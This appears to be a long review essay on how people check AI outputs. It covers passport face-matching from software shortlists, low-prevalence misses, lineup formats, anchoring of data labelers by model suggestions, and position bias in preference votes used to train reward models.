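The examiners did better than the other groups because they picked fewer wrong faces. When a list contained a match, they picked it about 18 percentage points more often than the other groups and picked a wrong face about 20 points less often. When a list had no match, they wrongly picked a face about 25 points less often. But they wrongly answered "not there" to lists with a match as often as the other groups did.

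The examiners' skill doesn't seem to come from practice alone. Years of employment did not predict accuracy in either group of passport staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Examiners had more training, worked with other specialists and may have stayed in the job because they were good at it. White and colleagues could not separate these causes, and seven examiners are too few to estimate their advantage precisely.

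In a separate test with pairs of faces, Towler and colleagues found that super-recognizers did well after two seconds, whereas examiners beat students only when given 30 seconds. The passport test allowed little more than two seconds per face, so it may understate how well examiners do in their normal work. Super-recognizers also tended to answer "same person" and made some of their false matches with great confidence. Examiners avoided such mistakes and answered "inconclusive" almost 10% of the time.

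Groups did best on an international test with 20 pairs of faces. Towler and colleagues found that teams from forensic laboratories scored 97.4%, compared with 91.0% for examiners, 88.0% for super-recognizers and 87.6% for face recognition programs. The differences among the last three could be due to chance. The researchers don't know how each team reached its decisions, so they can't tell which procedure to copy.

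An organization can also select people by testing them, but some tests predict performance better than others. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) had 114 students check passport lists of four faces in two sessions a week apart. Performance in the second session correlated moderately with scores on standard face tests (0.41 and 0.46) and more strongly with scores on the same kind of list a week earlier (0.60). Selecting people by test scores improved accuracy modestly, and averaging the answers of several people improved it further.

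### Better software, same human task

Face recognition has improved greatly since the passport experiments. The software used in those experiments found the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches on a benchmark with 1.6 million police photographs. Programs based on deep neural networks have since matched or beaten human experts at comparing pairs of good-quality photographs. Better software puts the right person on the list more often, but people still have to reject the list when that person isn't on it.

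People also don't take full advantage of software that is more accurate than they are. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants 160 pairs of faces with answers from a program that was right on every pair, and told them it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants improved with its help, but none reached 100%, because they overruled some of its correct answers. Something similar happened with doctors who had an AI's list of diagnoses. If a program is that much better than a person at judging a single pair, and stays that accurate on real searches, its own threshold may also be a better way than human judgment to decide when the list should be empty.

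### When matches are rare

Half the lists in the passport experiments contained a match, but very few do in real work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent.

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during screening than six of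 them did when they later read the same 100 cases in a separate session.

Much of the effect comes from a change in how willing people are to choose. For example, a person might judge one candidate at a time with a discriminability (d′) of 1.5 and set their threshold to make as few errors as possible.

| Share of candidates that match | Best threshold | Matches missed | Non-matches accepted | Overall accuracy |
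|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 76% | 1% | 91% |

So few candidates match in the second row that the most accurate threshold misses three-quarters of the matches. That threshold is a bad choice if misses do much more harm than false matches. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the best threshold for the second row is 0.75 again.

The same shift causes the opposite mistake when matches are common. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) had 224 trainees and untrained people compare 100 pairs of fingerprints and told them after each pair whether they were right.

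| Share of pairs that matched | Non-matching pairs called matches | Matching pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 90% | 70% | 13% |

Participants distinguished matching from mismatched pairs equally well in both conditions, but they were more willing to say "match" when most pairs matched. Many AI shortlists resemble that condition because they usually contain a right answer. If a coding agent produces a working patch for nine tasks out of ten, reviewers learn to expect one and may accept a faulty patch on the tenth. Improving the AI makes lists without a right answer rarer, so it may also make people worse at rejecting them.

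The evidence for faces is less consistent. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed nearly 50% of mismatched faces when 10% of pairs were mismatches, compared with 25% when half were. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites two studies that found no significant difference. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), rarity can make people less or more ready to say yes, depending on whether they learn after each case if they were right. Passport officers seldom learn which frauds they missed, so results from experiments with feedback may not apply to them.

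Remedies have mostly failed. Growns and colleagues found that neither forensic training nor comparing the prints area by area reduced the effect, and they report that warnings, slower responses and a chance to correct answers had largely failed in earlier work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. That is what you'd expect if it made people more willing to say yes but no better at telling targets from non-targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes another cause, that people's attention drifts when they rarely find anything. If so, shorter shifts might help more than advice about thresholds.

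People's expectations about how often a list contains a match can persist after that share changes. Boudry, Nador and Ramon (2024) found this in *Determinants of Face Recognition*, in which 60 people looked for faces they had learned in sets of three. The researchers disabled the "none" key when every set contained a learned face, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of expectation from that of being forced to choose. The result is still a reason not to train reviewers only on lists that contain the right answer.

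### Candidates together or one at a time

The traditional simultaneous lineup shows a witness everyone at once. In 1985, Lindsay and Wells proposed that police show lineup members one at a time instead. A witness who sees a single face can't compare it with the faces still to come, so this sequential procedure should discourage relative judgments. In the original version, the lineup ends as soon as the witness says yes.

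Early experiments seemed to favor the sequential lineup because witnesses picked far fewer innocent suspects and only slightly fewer culprits. Police in Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of US jurisdictions adopted some version of it. But researchers had usually relied on the ratio of hits to false alarms, which favors whichever procedure makes people less willing to choose. Several later studies compared ROC curves instead and found that simultaneous lineups produced more correct identifications at the same rate of false ones.

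Kaesler and colleagues argued that those curves can't show whether people judge faces better in a simultaneous lineup. In a sequential lineup that stops at the first yes, a witness who picks a filler early never sees the culprit. This lowers the curve even if the witness can tell the faces apart equally well. So they built a separate signal detection model for each procedure. In 22 earlier studies with 3,871 participants, average discriminability was 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In their own experiment with 589 people, it was 1.83 for simultaneous lineups and 1.89 for sequential ones. In both analyses, people were less willing to choose in sequential lineups.

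| Response in their experiment | Together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Target present: picked her | 71% | 58% |
| Target present: picked someone else | 15% | 16% |
| Target present: rejected the lineup | 14% | 25% |
| Target absent: picked someone | 57% | 43% |
| Target absent: rejected the lineup | 43% | 57% |

If half the lineups contain the target, people are right 57% of the time with the simultaneous procedure and 58% with the sequential one. If people responded the same way whatever proportion of lineups contained the target, they would be right 68% of the time with the simultaneous procedure and 58% with the sequential one when nine lineups in ten contained it, and 46% and 57% of the time, respectively, when one in ten did. A designer who compared the procedures at only one such proportion could mistake a difference in willingness to choose for a general advantage.

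Wixted and Mickes (2025) make a stronger case for simultaneous lineups in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. They analyzed a laboratory experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 participants and a field study of 348 lineups by the Houston police. In both studies, witnesses who saw the faces one at a time went through the whole lineup even if they had already said yes to a face. Discriminability was higher for simultaneous lineups than for these sequential ones, both in the laboratory (1.96 against 1.69) and in Houston (2.93 against 2.03).

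The Houston figures are less certain because nobody knows which suspects were guilty. Wixted and Mickes used a signal detection model to estimate that 65% of the lineups had an innocent suspect. They tested the model on the laboratory data, withholding which lineups contained the culprit. It estimated that the culprit was in 45% of the simultaneous lineups and 60% of the sequential ones, and the true figures were 50% and 61%. This supports the method, but the check isn't independent, because Wixted also led the original analysis of the Houston data.

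In the laboratory counts, every wrong pick can also be treated as an error, as on an AI shortlist. When the culprit was present, people picked him in 64% of simultaneous lineups and 56% of sequential ones. When he was absent, they wrongly picked someone in 40% of simultaneous lineups and 42% of sequential ones. The sequential procedure did worse on both kinds of list. The extra caution seen in older experiments did not appear here. It may have come from stopping at the first yes, but the studies differ in other ways too.

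The experiment by Naser and colleagues more closely resembles choosing from an AI shortlist. They had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds, then look for it in lists of 50 faces that software had ranked by similarity. Participants could bring back the original photograph and compare it with any candidate. On lists without the right face, they picked a wrong one 28% of the time when the faces appeared in a grid, 41% when they saw four at a time and 40% when they saw one at a time. Layout made no significant difference when the right face was present. The result is tentative, because each combination of layout and instructions had only 20 participants and the difference between the grid and single faces fell just short of statistical significance. But it does not support the idea that showing candidates one at a time prevents wrong picks.

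For most AI shortlists, showing the candidates together is a better default than showing them one at a time. People can compare the candidates, and they don't miss a good one because they accepted an earlier one. If reviewers choose too readily, changing the instructions is simpler than hiding the other candidates.

### Deciding when to reject

Instructions should state that the list may lack the right answer and how often this happens, if the organization knows. Rejecting a list should take no more effort than picking from it. For example, reviewers who have to write an explanation only when they reject have a reason to accept a doubtful patch.

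Reviewers also need to know what each mistake costs. If a wrong pick costs W and a rejection costs R, then picking the best candidate is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds

1 − R/W.

Suppose a faulty patch takes ten hours to find and repair, while another round of patches takes two. A reviewer should then accept a patch only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. If another round took eight hours, the threshold would fall to 20%.

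People's stated confidence helps identify doubtful picks. Wixted and Mickes report that about 97% of highly confident suspect identifications were correct, but that figure excludes picks of fillers. The table includes every wrong pick in the simultaneous laboratory lineups. It also shows estimates for other levels of coverage, which assume that people would respond in the same way, though the low-prevalence effect suggests they might not.

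| Confidence in the pick | Right if coverage is 90% | Right if coverage is 50% | Right if coverage is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (90–100) | 95% | 86% | 46% |
| Medium (70–80) | 80% | 57% | 16% |
| Low (0–60) | 57% | 33% | 7% |

When the list usually includes the right answer, a second person could check the low-confidence picks. Even confident picks need checking if the list rarely includes it.

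### Who checks, and what happens next

The Australian passport office already used two stages, in which review staff flagged suspicious applications and examiners then studied the flagged cases. This arrangement is much better at correcting wrong picks than misses. Suppose 10 of 4,000 applications are fraudulent and the software lists the earlier photograph for all 10. If the review staff find 6 of them and wrongly pick a face for 40% of the other applicants, they flag 1,602 cases, of which 1,596 are false alarms. Examiners can clear most of those, but they never see the four frauds that the staff missed.

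The people at the first stage should therefore be good at avoiding misses, while those at the second should be good at avoiding false matches. Examiners fit the second role well. Super-recognizers may suit the first because they are fast and tend to answer "same person", although Towler and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

The best response to a rejected list depends on coverage, the share of lists that contain the right answer. In the simultaneous lineups of Kaesler and colleagues, people rejected 14% of lineups when the target was present and 43% when the target was absent. If reviewers rejected lists at the same rates and coverage were 90%, about 74% of the rejected lists would still contain the right answer, so a second person should look at the list before the AI makes a new one. If only one list in 400 contained the right answer, fewer than 0.1% of the rejected lists would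 contain it, and rechecking them all would be a poor use of time.

If the AI can't solve the problem, each new list gives the reviewer another chance to accept a wrong answer. A reviewer who accepts something from half of all lists with no correct patch has an 87.5% chance of accepting a faulty one within three rounds. An organization can limit this risk by capping the number of rounds, after which a person writes the patch or the team tries a different method.

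## AI suggestions in data labeling

Data labeling means attaching labels, such as the topic of a comment or the opinion in a tweet, to examples so that researchers can analyze them or use them to train and test AI models. In model-assisted labeling, a model proposes one or more labels for each example, and a person accepts, edits or replaces them. The proposed labels are a shortlist, often with only one candidate.

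Labeling tools show AI-suggested labels in different ways. A tool can print the suggestions beside the example and leave the answer form blank, so the labeler still has to enter every answer. It can use the same layout but state that the suggestions come from an AI. Or it can pre-fill the form, so a labeler who changes nothing accepts the model's labels.

### Three ways to show a suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared these three displays in an experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Workers could give each quote any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", or none. The task was subjective, and people who labeled the same quotes without help showed only low to moderate agreement. Five people labeled each quote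 in each condition, and a label counted as the group's answer if at least three chose it.

The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose. The suggestions came from a 2023 version of the model.

| Workers choosing the label | No suggestions | With suggestions (range over the three displays) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
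| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

How a suggestion was displayed made less difference than whether workers saw one at all. Workers agreed unanimously most often when labels were pre-filled (38%), but all three displays more than doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority chose. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

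A majority vote can make the effect on individual workers look larger than it was. Suppose five people each choose a suggested label with a probability of 40%, independently of one another. At least three of them will choose it 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's probability by 25 points, to 65%, the majority will choose it 76% of the time, an increase of 44 points.

Workers took longer on average with suggestions, spending 66 seconds on each quote with pre-filled labels and 78 or 79 seconds with suggestions in text, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. Only the assisted workers had to answer a question about the quality of the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time. Assisted workers felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

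### Why the model's measured score rises

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with those that people chose. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

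The label "basing decisions on data" shows how an answer key changes when the people who make it have seen the model's suggestions. A majority of annotators gave this label to 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions in text. The F1 scores Schroeder and colleagues report for the label imply that GPT-4 suggested it for 18 quotes, including all 4 that the unassisted majority chose.

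| Answer key | Quotes with the label | Also labeled by GPT-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted workers | 4 | 4 | 22% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Assisted workers | 19 | 15 | 83% | 79% | 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both rows, and only the answer key differs. Changing the key raised GPT-4's average F1 score across all 20 labels from 0.47 to 0.79. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers tested it against labels from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

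An answer key is useful for testing a model only if it provides evidence that doesn't come from the model. When labelers copy a model's mistakes into the key, the model gets credit for them. If labelers accepted every suggestion, even a very poor model would get a perfect score. The key would also unfairly penalize other models for avoiding the first model's mistakes.

### Agreement without accuracy

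The increase from 4 quotes to 19 doesn't show which group was right. The unassisted workers may have overlooked the label, since a label that each person notices only some of the time can easily fall short of a majority of five. Or GPT-4 may have applied "basing decisions on data" too broadly, and the workers may have accepted its suggestions. Agreement would rise in either case, and the experiment had no independent answers to check the labels against.

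The difference would matter to anyone using the labels. "Data" was the least common of the three personal motives for vaccination on the label list when workers were unassisted, but it tied for second place when they were assisted.

Researchers usually treat agreement between labelers as a sign of quality, but it is a much weaker sign when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. Any two of them agree in 68% of cases, and the majority is right in 94%. If all five instead copy a model that is right 70% of the time, they always agree but are right in only 70% of cases.

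Experts can also follow a model's suggestions closely. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4's F1 score against the experts' labels rose from about 0.50 to 0.75, with gains in both precision and recall.

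Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions clearly influenced them, but the study had no independent answer key, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

In an earlier stage of the same study, the four experts drew up the list of topics. The two who saw GPT-4's list mostly merged or removed its topics and ended with 12, while the two who worked without it ended with 27. The four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance. With only two experts in each group, the difference may partly reflect personal habits or the interviews they read. But it suggests that reviewers may correct a model's suggestions without looking hard for what is missing.

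### When suggestions make labels more accurate

Suggestions improve accuracy if

*m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *f* > unassisted accuracy,

where *m* is the share of suggestions that are right, *s* is how often labelers keep a right suggestion, and *f* is how often they replace a wrong one with the right label. Good suggestions can therefore help even people who rarely correct the bad ones.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a German experiment in which suggestions had a large benefit. In it, 21 students judged whether tweets were unrelated to government measures against the pandemic, neutral towards them, supportive or opposed. One group worked without help. A second saw suggestions from a language model trained on tweets that experts had labeled, and a third saw suggestions from a version that also learned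 from each student's own answers.

On 60 tweets with expert labels, accuracy was 71% without suggestions, 91% in the second group and 83% in the third. But these tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. As a result, 97% of the second group's suggestions on them were right, compared with 68% when the researchers tested the model on tweets held back from training. Students in the second group who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, six points more than the group did.

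The formula gives a rough estimate of how the students would have done with more typical suggestions. To score 91% when 97% of suggestions were right, they must have kept between 91% and 94% of the right ones. If they had kept the same share when only 68% of suggestions were right, they would have needed to correct about a quarter of the wrong ones to match the unassisted group.

The students may well have managed that, because they didn't accept suggestions blindly. Across all tweets, the second group rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions, and the rate hardly changed between the first and second rounds. They often corrected suggestions that were wrong because of a single word in the tweet. For example, one tweet was about the "protective measures" taken by the fashion model Naomi Campbell, who had worn a protective suit on a trip, and the AI labeled it as a comment on government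 policy.

More recent models can label more accurately than the people they assist. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model labeled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher. Following such a model's suggestions would improve the trainees' accuracy more than the senior researcher's. The study recommends checking for each new task whether the model outperforms trained labelers who aren't experts.

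### Which mistakes people catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people correct a model when the task has an objective answer. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of mistakes.

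| Mistake in the suggestion | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

All of these mistakes had objectively correct answers, but some took more understanding to notice than others. People also rejected good suggestions when they lacked the necessary knowledge. In one table, people had to know about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognize that a figure was correct, and only 21% accepted it.

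Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when correcting them took more effort. Those who had to type the right number whenever they called a suggestion wrong missed more errors than those who only had to click. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. If missed errors are the main concern, a tool could let the first labeler flag a doubtful suggestion with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

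A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more. Those with a more negative view were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. This advantage may depend on the high error rate of the suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, skeptics might lose more by rejecting good suggestions than they gain by catching bad ones. The experiment had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed people overall.

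In another study, trained labelers changed most suggestions, but those suggestions had visible gaps. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) had five people label sentences from Brazilian television news with the kinds of scenes the words call to mind, such as buying or moving, and the participants in each scene. When software labeled the sentences first, the labelers accepted 6.6% of its suggestions unchanged and deleted 19.7%. They used an average of 81 different scene labels per document with the suggestions and 68 without them, so the suggestions did not make their labels less varied.

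The software had supplied only 34% of the scene participants that the rules required, so labelers knew that most proposals were incomplete and had to work on them. This may explain why they changed so many, so the study is weak evidence that trained people would resist a suggestion that looked complete.

These studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects of expertise, objective answers and suggestion quality. But neither expertise nor an objective answer is enough to prevent anchoring. The policy experts moved toward GPT-4's labels, and people checking emissions figures missed most of the errors that they needed to know the rules to spot. It seems to matter more whether the model is right more often than the labeler and whether its mistakes are easy to see.

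### Faster labeling

Some labelers save time with AI suggestions. In *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced labelers marked opinions in restaurant reviews, such as whether a customer liked the food or the service. They took 24 seconds per example with a language model's suggestions and 35 seconds without, a reduction of about 30%. The policy experts studied by Choi and colleagues worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. In the Brazilian study, the average time per sentence fell only from 15 minutes to 13.

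Neither Hellwig and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues measured accuracy, so their speed results are hard to interpret. Labelers may be faster because entering an answer takes less work, which would be a real saving. But they may instead be checking less carefully, in which case an organization would be paying them to approve the model's answers.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to have labelers record their own answer before they see the model's. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a field experiment that used this order with a nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach in rural Ghana. Evaluators graded six essay answers in each of 697 applications from 1 to 5. For some applications, they then saw GPT-4's grade and could revise their own.

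Evaluators' grades matched GPT-4's 36% of the time before they saw its grade and 47.7% of the time afterward. When the two grades initially differed, evaluators changed theirs in only 28.5% of cases, often without moving all the way to GPT-4's, and the final grades still differed in 80.6%. Evaluators were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one.

Their independence was a disadvantage, because GPT-4's grades were better at identifying good applicants. The researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures for deciding who would be invited to an in-person assessment. The staff who ran the assessment didn't know which procedure had been used. The table gives the estimated percentage of applicants who later received and accepted an offer.

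| Who graded the application | Received an offer | Accepted an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| Evaluators, then shown GPT-4's grade | 25.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 alone | 38.0 | 25.8 |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. GPT-4 gave higher grades and so invited more people, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage. Among the 30 or so applicants each procedure ranked highest, about 57% received an offer when GPT-4 graded alone, compared with 31% when evaluators graded alone. Seeing GPT-4's grades made evaluators 13% to 17% slower.

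The experiment doesn't show that answering first caused the evaluators' resistance, because no group saw GPT-4's grade before choosing its own. Evaluators may also have distrusted GPT-4 for other reasons. They overrode it more often on the many essays that applicants had used AI to write, apparently because it didn't penalize them. Still, McDuff and colleagues suspected that answering first had a similar effect on the doctors in their diagnosis trial.

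This drawback is easier to accept for labels that will test a model, because the labeler's first answer provides the independent evidence needed, even if the model's answer is better. An organization can keep both answers, score the model against the first, and use the second where accuracy matters more than independence.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a similar procedure for labeling what a sentence reveals about its speaker. Labelers saw the model's output only after making their own judgments, and an expert later reviewed cases where the two disagreed. The model had caught some labels that people had missed. For example, it labeled the speaker of an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as vegetarian. This kind of review can find omissions without the model influencing the first answers, but it can't find mistakes that the labelers and the model both made.

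### Showing alternatives

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing labelers alternative labels or the model's confidence might reduce the model's influence, but they did not test either. Seeing alternatives could remind labelers that a question has more than one reasonable answer, but it could also anchor them to a list instead of a single label, as may have happened to the experts who edited GPT-4's topics. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors copied a wrong first diagnosis more often when it headed a list of five than when it appeared alone. A team that wants to show alternatives should therefore first compare them with a single suggestion.

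### Keeping an unassisted sample

The most direct way to protect a test is to have people label some examples without seeing the model's suggestions. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents whose tools return wrong results without warning, checked its automatic scoring against human labels. Three people labeled each of 100 attempts, and the researchers locked these labels before revealing the automatic ones. The automatic label for whether the agent had noticed the problem matched the human majority in 87 of the 100 attempts. The labelers then reviewed the automatic labels, but the researchers relied mainly on the labels people gave before this review.

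Teams may want to drop the unassisted stage because it takes longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes two people who checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 pieces of text. In a second round without the model's labels, agreement was only slightly lower, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore had them review the model's labels for another 160 texts. This may have been a sensible way to produce labels, but agreement with the model on those texts doesn't independently test its accuracy. The trial also can't rule out that the model's labels substantially influenced the reviewers, because it involved only two people and they had already seen how the model labeled similar texts.

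If labeling without suggestions takes 50% longer, labeling a random tenth of the examples that way adds only 5% to the total time. This unassisted sample can also reveal changes in how often people use each label, such as the jump from 4 quotes to 19.

However, the sample has to be large enough for the question. With 300 examples, an overall agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. But a label that applies to 2% of examples, as "basing decisions on data" did for the unassisted workers, would appear only about six times. A team that cares about rare labels needs a larger sample, or extra unassisted examples chosen as likely to have those labels. Some of the extra examples should be ones the model did not flag, because otherwise the team can't tell what the model misses.

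## Preference labels and best-of-n review

In preference labeling, an AI writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person records which is better. Developers use these labels to test models and to train reward models, which score new responses. In a method called best-of-n, a reward model chooses among many responses to one prompt. If the labelers' choices were biased, the reward model can learn that bias and apply it to responses no labeler saw.

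### From choices to scores

Labelers can compare two responses or rank a longer list. In 2022, OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2), but they aren't independent. If the labeler misjudges one response, up to eight of the pairs may be wrong.

More recent public collections mostly use pairs of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs, each judged by three to five people. Labelers choose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), or say that neither response is valid. The researchers average the three scores that agree most and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points.

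This filtering makes labelers look more consistent than they are, because the agreement figures calculated afterward cover only the pairs that people found easy to agree on. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier collection that used the same method. Agreement was 0.49 before filtering and 0.84 afterward, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.88 once the researchers also dropped pairs with an average near zero.

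The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score, r, and assumes that

P(response 1 wins) = logistic(r₁ − r₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 0.41 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 60%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%.

A reward model is typically a language model with an added layer that outputs one score per response. For each pair of responses, training raises the score of the chosen one and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the model had assigned the choice a lower probability. A choice assigned a 60% probability produces a change proportional to 0.4, and one assigned 40% produces a change proportional to 0.6. Training uses the choice but not the reason for it, so if people choose longer responses because they are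 longer, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher.

Giving each candidate a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that it fails for votes comparing similar AI models, because the same gap in scores then corresponds to different odds.

### Adding position to the model

If people favor a position, the formula needs another term:

P(first wins) = logistic(r₁ − r₂ + δ).

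A positive δ favors the first response and a negative one favors the second. With δ = 0.10, a response that would win 60% of the time at δ = 0 wins 62.4% of the time when it is first and 57.6% when it is second.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, labelers preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This gap of 5.1 percentage points, reported as a 5.1% position difference, is not an estimate of δ. Wang and colleagues suggest that labelers may favor what they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Labelers had also rated each response's helpfulness, and the second scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. That would be expected if the second responses were better, but labelers saw both responses while rating them, so position could have influenced the ratings too.

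In the newer HelpSteer3 data, the average preference was almost exactly neutral, at −0.003. But the average for code was −0.128, favoring the first response, while all other categories slightly favored the second. With 8,857 code pairs, the preference on code is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to models being placed unevenly between the two positions.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) provides a better test because it assigns models at random. Visitors to the website write a prompt, compare two anonymous responses side by side and vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzed 115,396 votes from 2024 and 2025. Appearing on the right raised a response's score by 0.02 (standard error 0.01), so the right-hand response would win about 50.5% of evenly matched pairs.

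*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the left response won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes in Compar:IA, the French government's arena. This near-even split is weak evidence that position doesn't matter, because it may come from how the data release was constructed.

Programmers showed a much larger bias in Copilot Arena, a tool that shows two code completions in random order, one above the other. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes and found that users took the top completion 86% of the time. The table converts the results to δ, treating the responses as evenly matched on average.

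| Data | Share won by the first, left or top response | δ |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 46.7% of decided pairs | −0.13 |
| Arena | 49.5% (estimated) | −0.02 |
| Compar:IA | 49.9% | 0.00 |
| Copilot Arena | 86% | 1.8 |

The interface may explain why Copilot Arena is so different. Users pressed Tab to accept the top completion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed Tab automatically, because users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one. But 6 seconds is enough time to read the top completion, find it acceptable and stop. People who want to get on with their work have little reason to look for the better of two usable completions, whereas Arena visitors come to compare responses.

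An earlier post, LMArena's *Copilot Arena*, concluded that position affected some models more than others. When shown at the bottom, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 23.4% of the time and a Gemini model only 12.8%. That difference could also arise if position affected every model equally. Users chose the top completion 82% of the time, which corresponds to a δ of about 1.5. With that bias, models that would win 58% and 40% of the time without it would win about 23% and 13% of the time at the bottom.

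### Random order and favorite-first order

If δ is 0.10 and the order is random, the response that should win 60% of the time wins an average of (62.4 + 57.6) ÷ 2 = 60.0% of the time. The bias nearly cancels because the response gains about as much from being first as it loses from being second.

Random order is less effective against a large bias. With δ = 1.8, the same response wins 90% of the time at the top and 20% at the bottom, an average of 55%. The better response still wins a majority of votes, but its lead over an even split has halved, so detecting that lead takes about four times as many votes.

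If the system always puts the response with the higher reward-model score first, position bias doesn't cancel out. When the two responses are equally good, the higher-scoring one wins 52.5% of the time with δ = 0.10 and 86% with Copilot Arena's bias, however many votes the developers collect. Training the reward model on those votes widens the score gap without any evidence that the higher-scoring response is better.

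Recording the order lets developers estimate δ only if the data contain suitable comparisons. If a pair appears in just one order and the first response wins 62.4% of the time, its true win rate might be 62.4% with no order bias or 60% with δ = 0.10. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves which sets of comparisons can distinguish these explanations. The simplest solution is to show some pairs in both orders. The paper also shows that averaging the two orders doesn't exactly recover the original scores, so including δ in the model is better. The method was designed for AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people.

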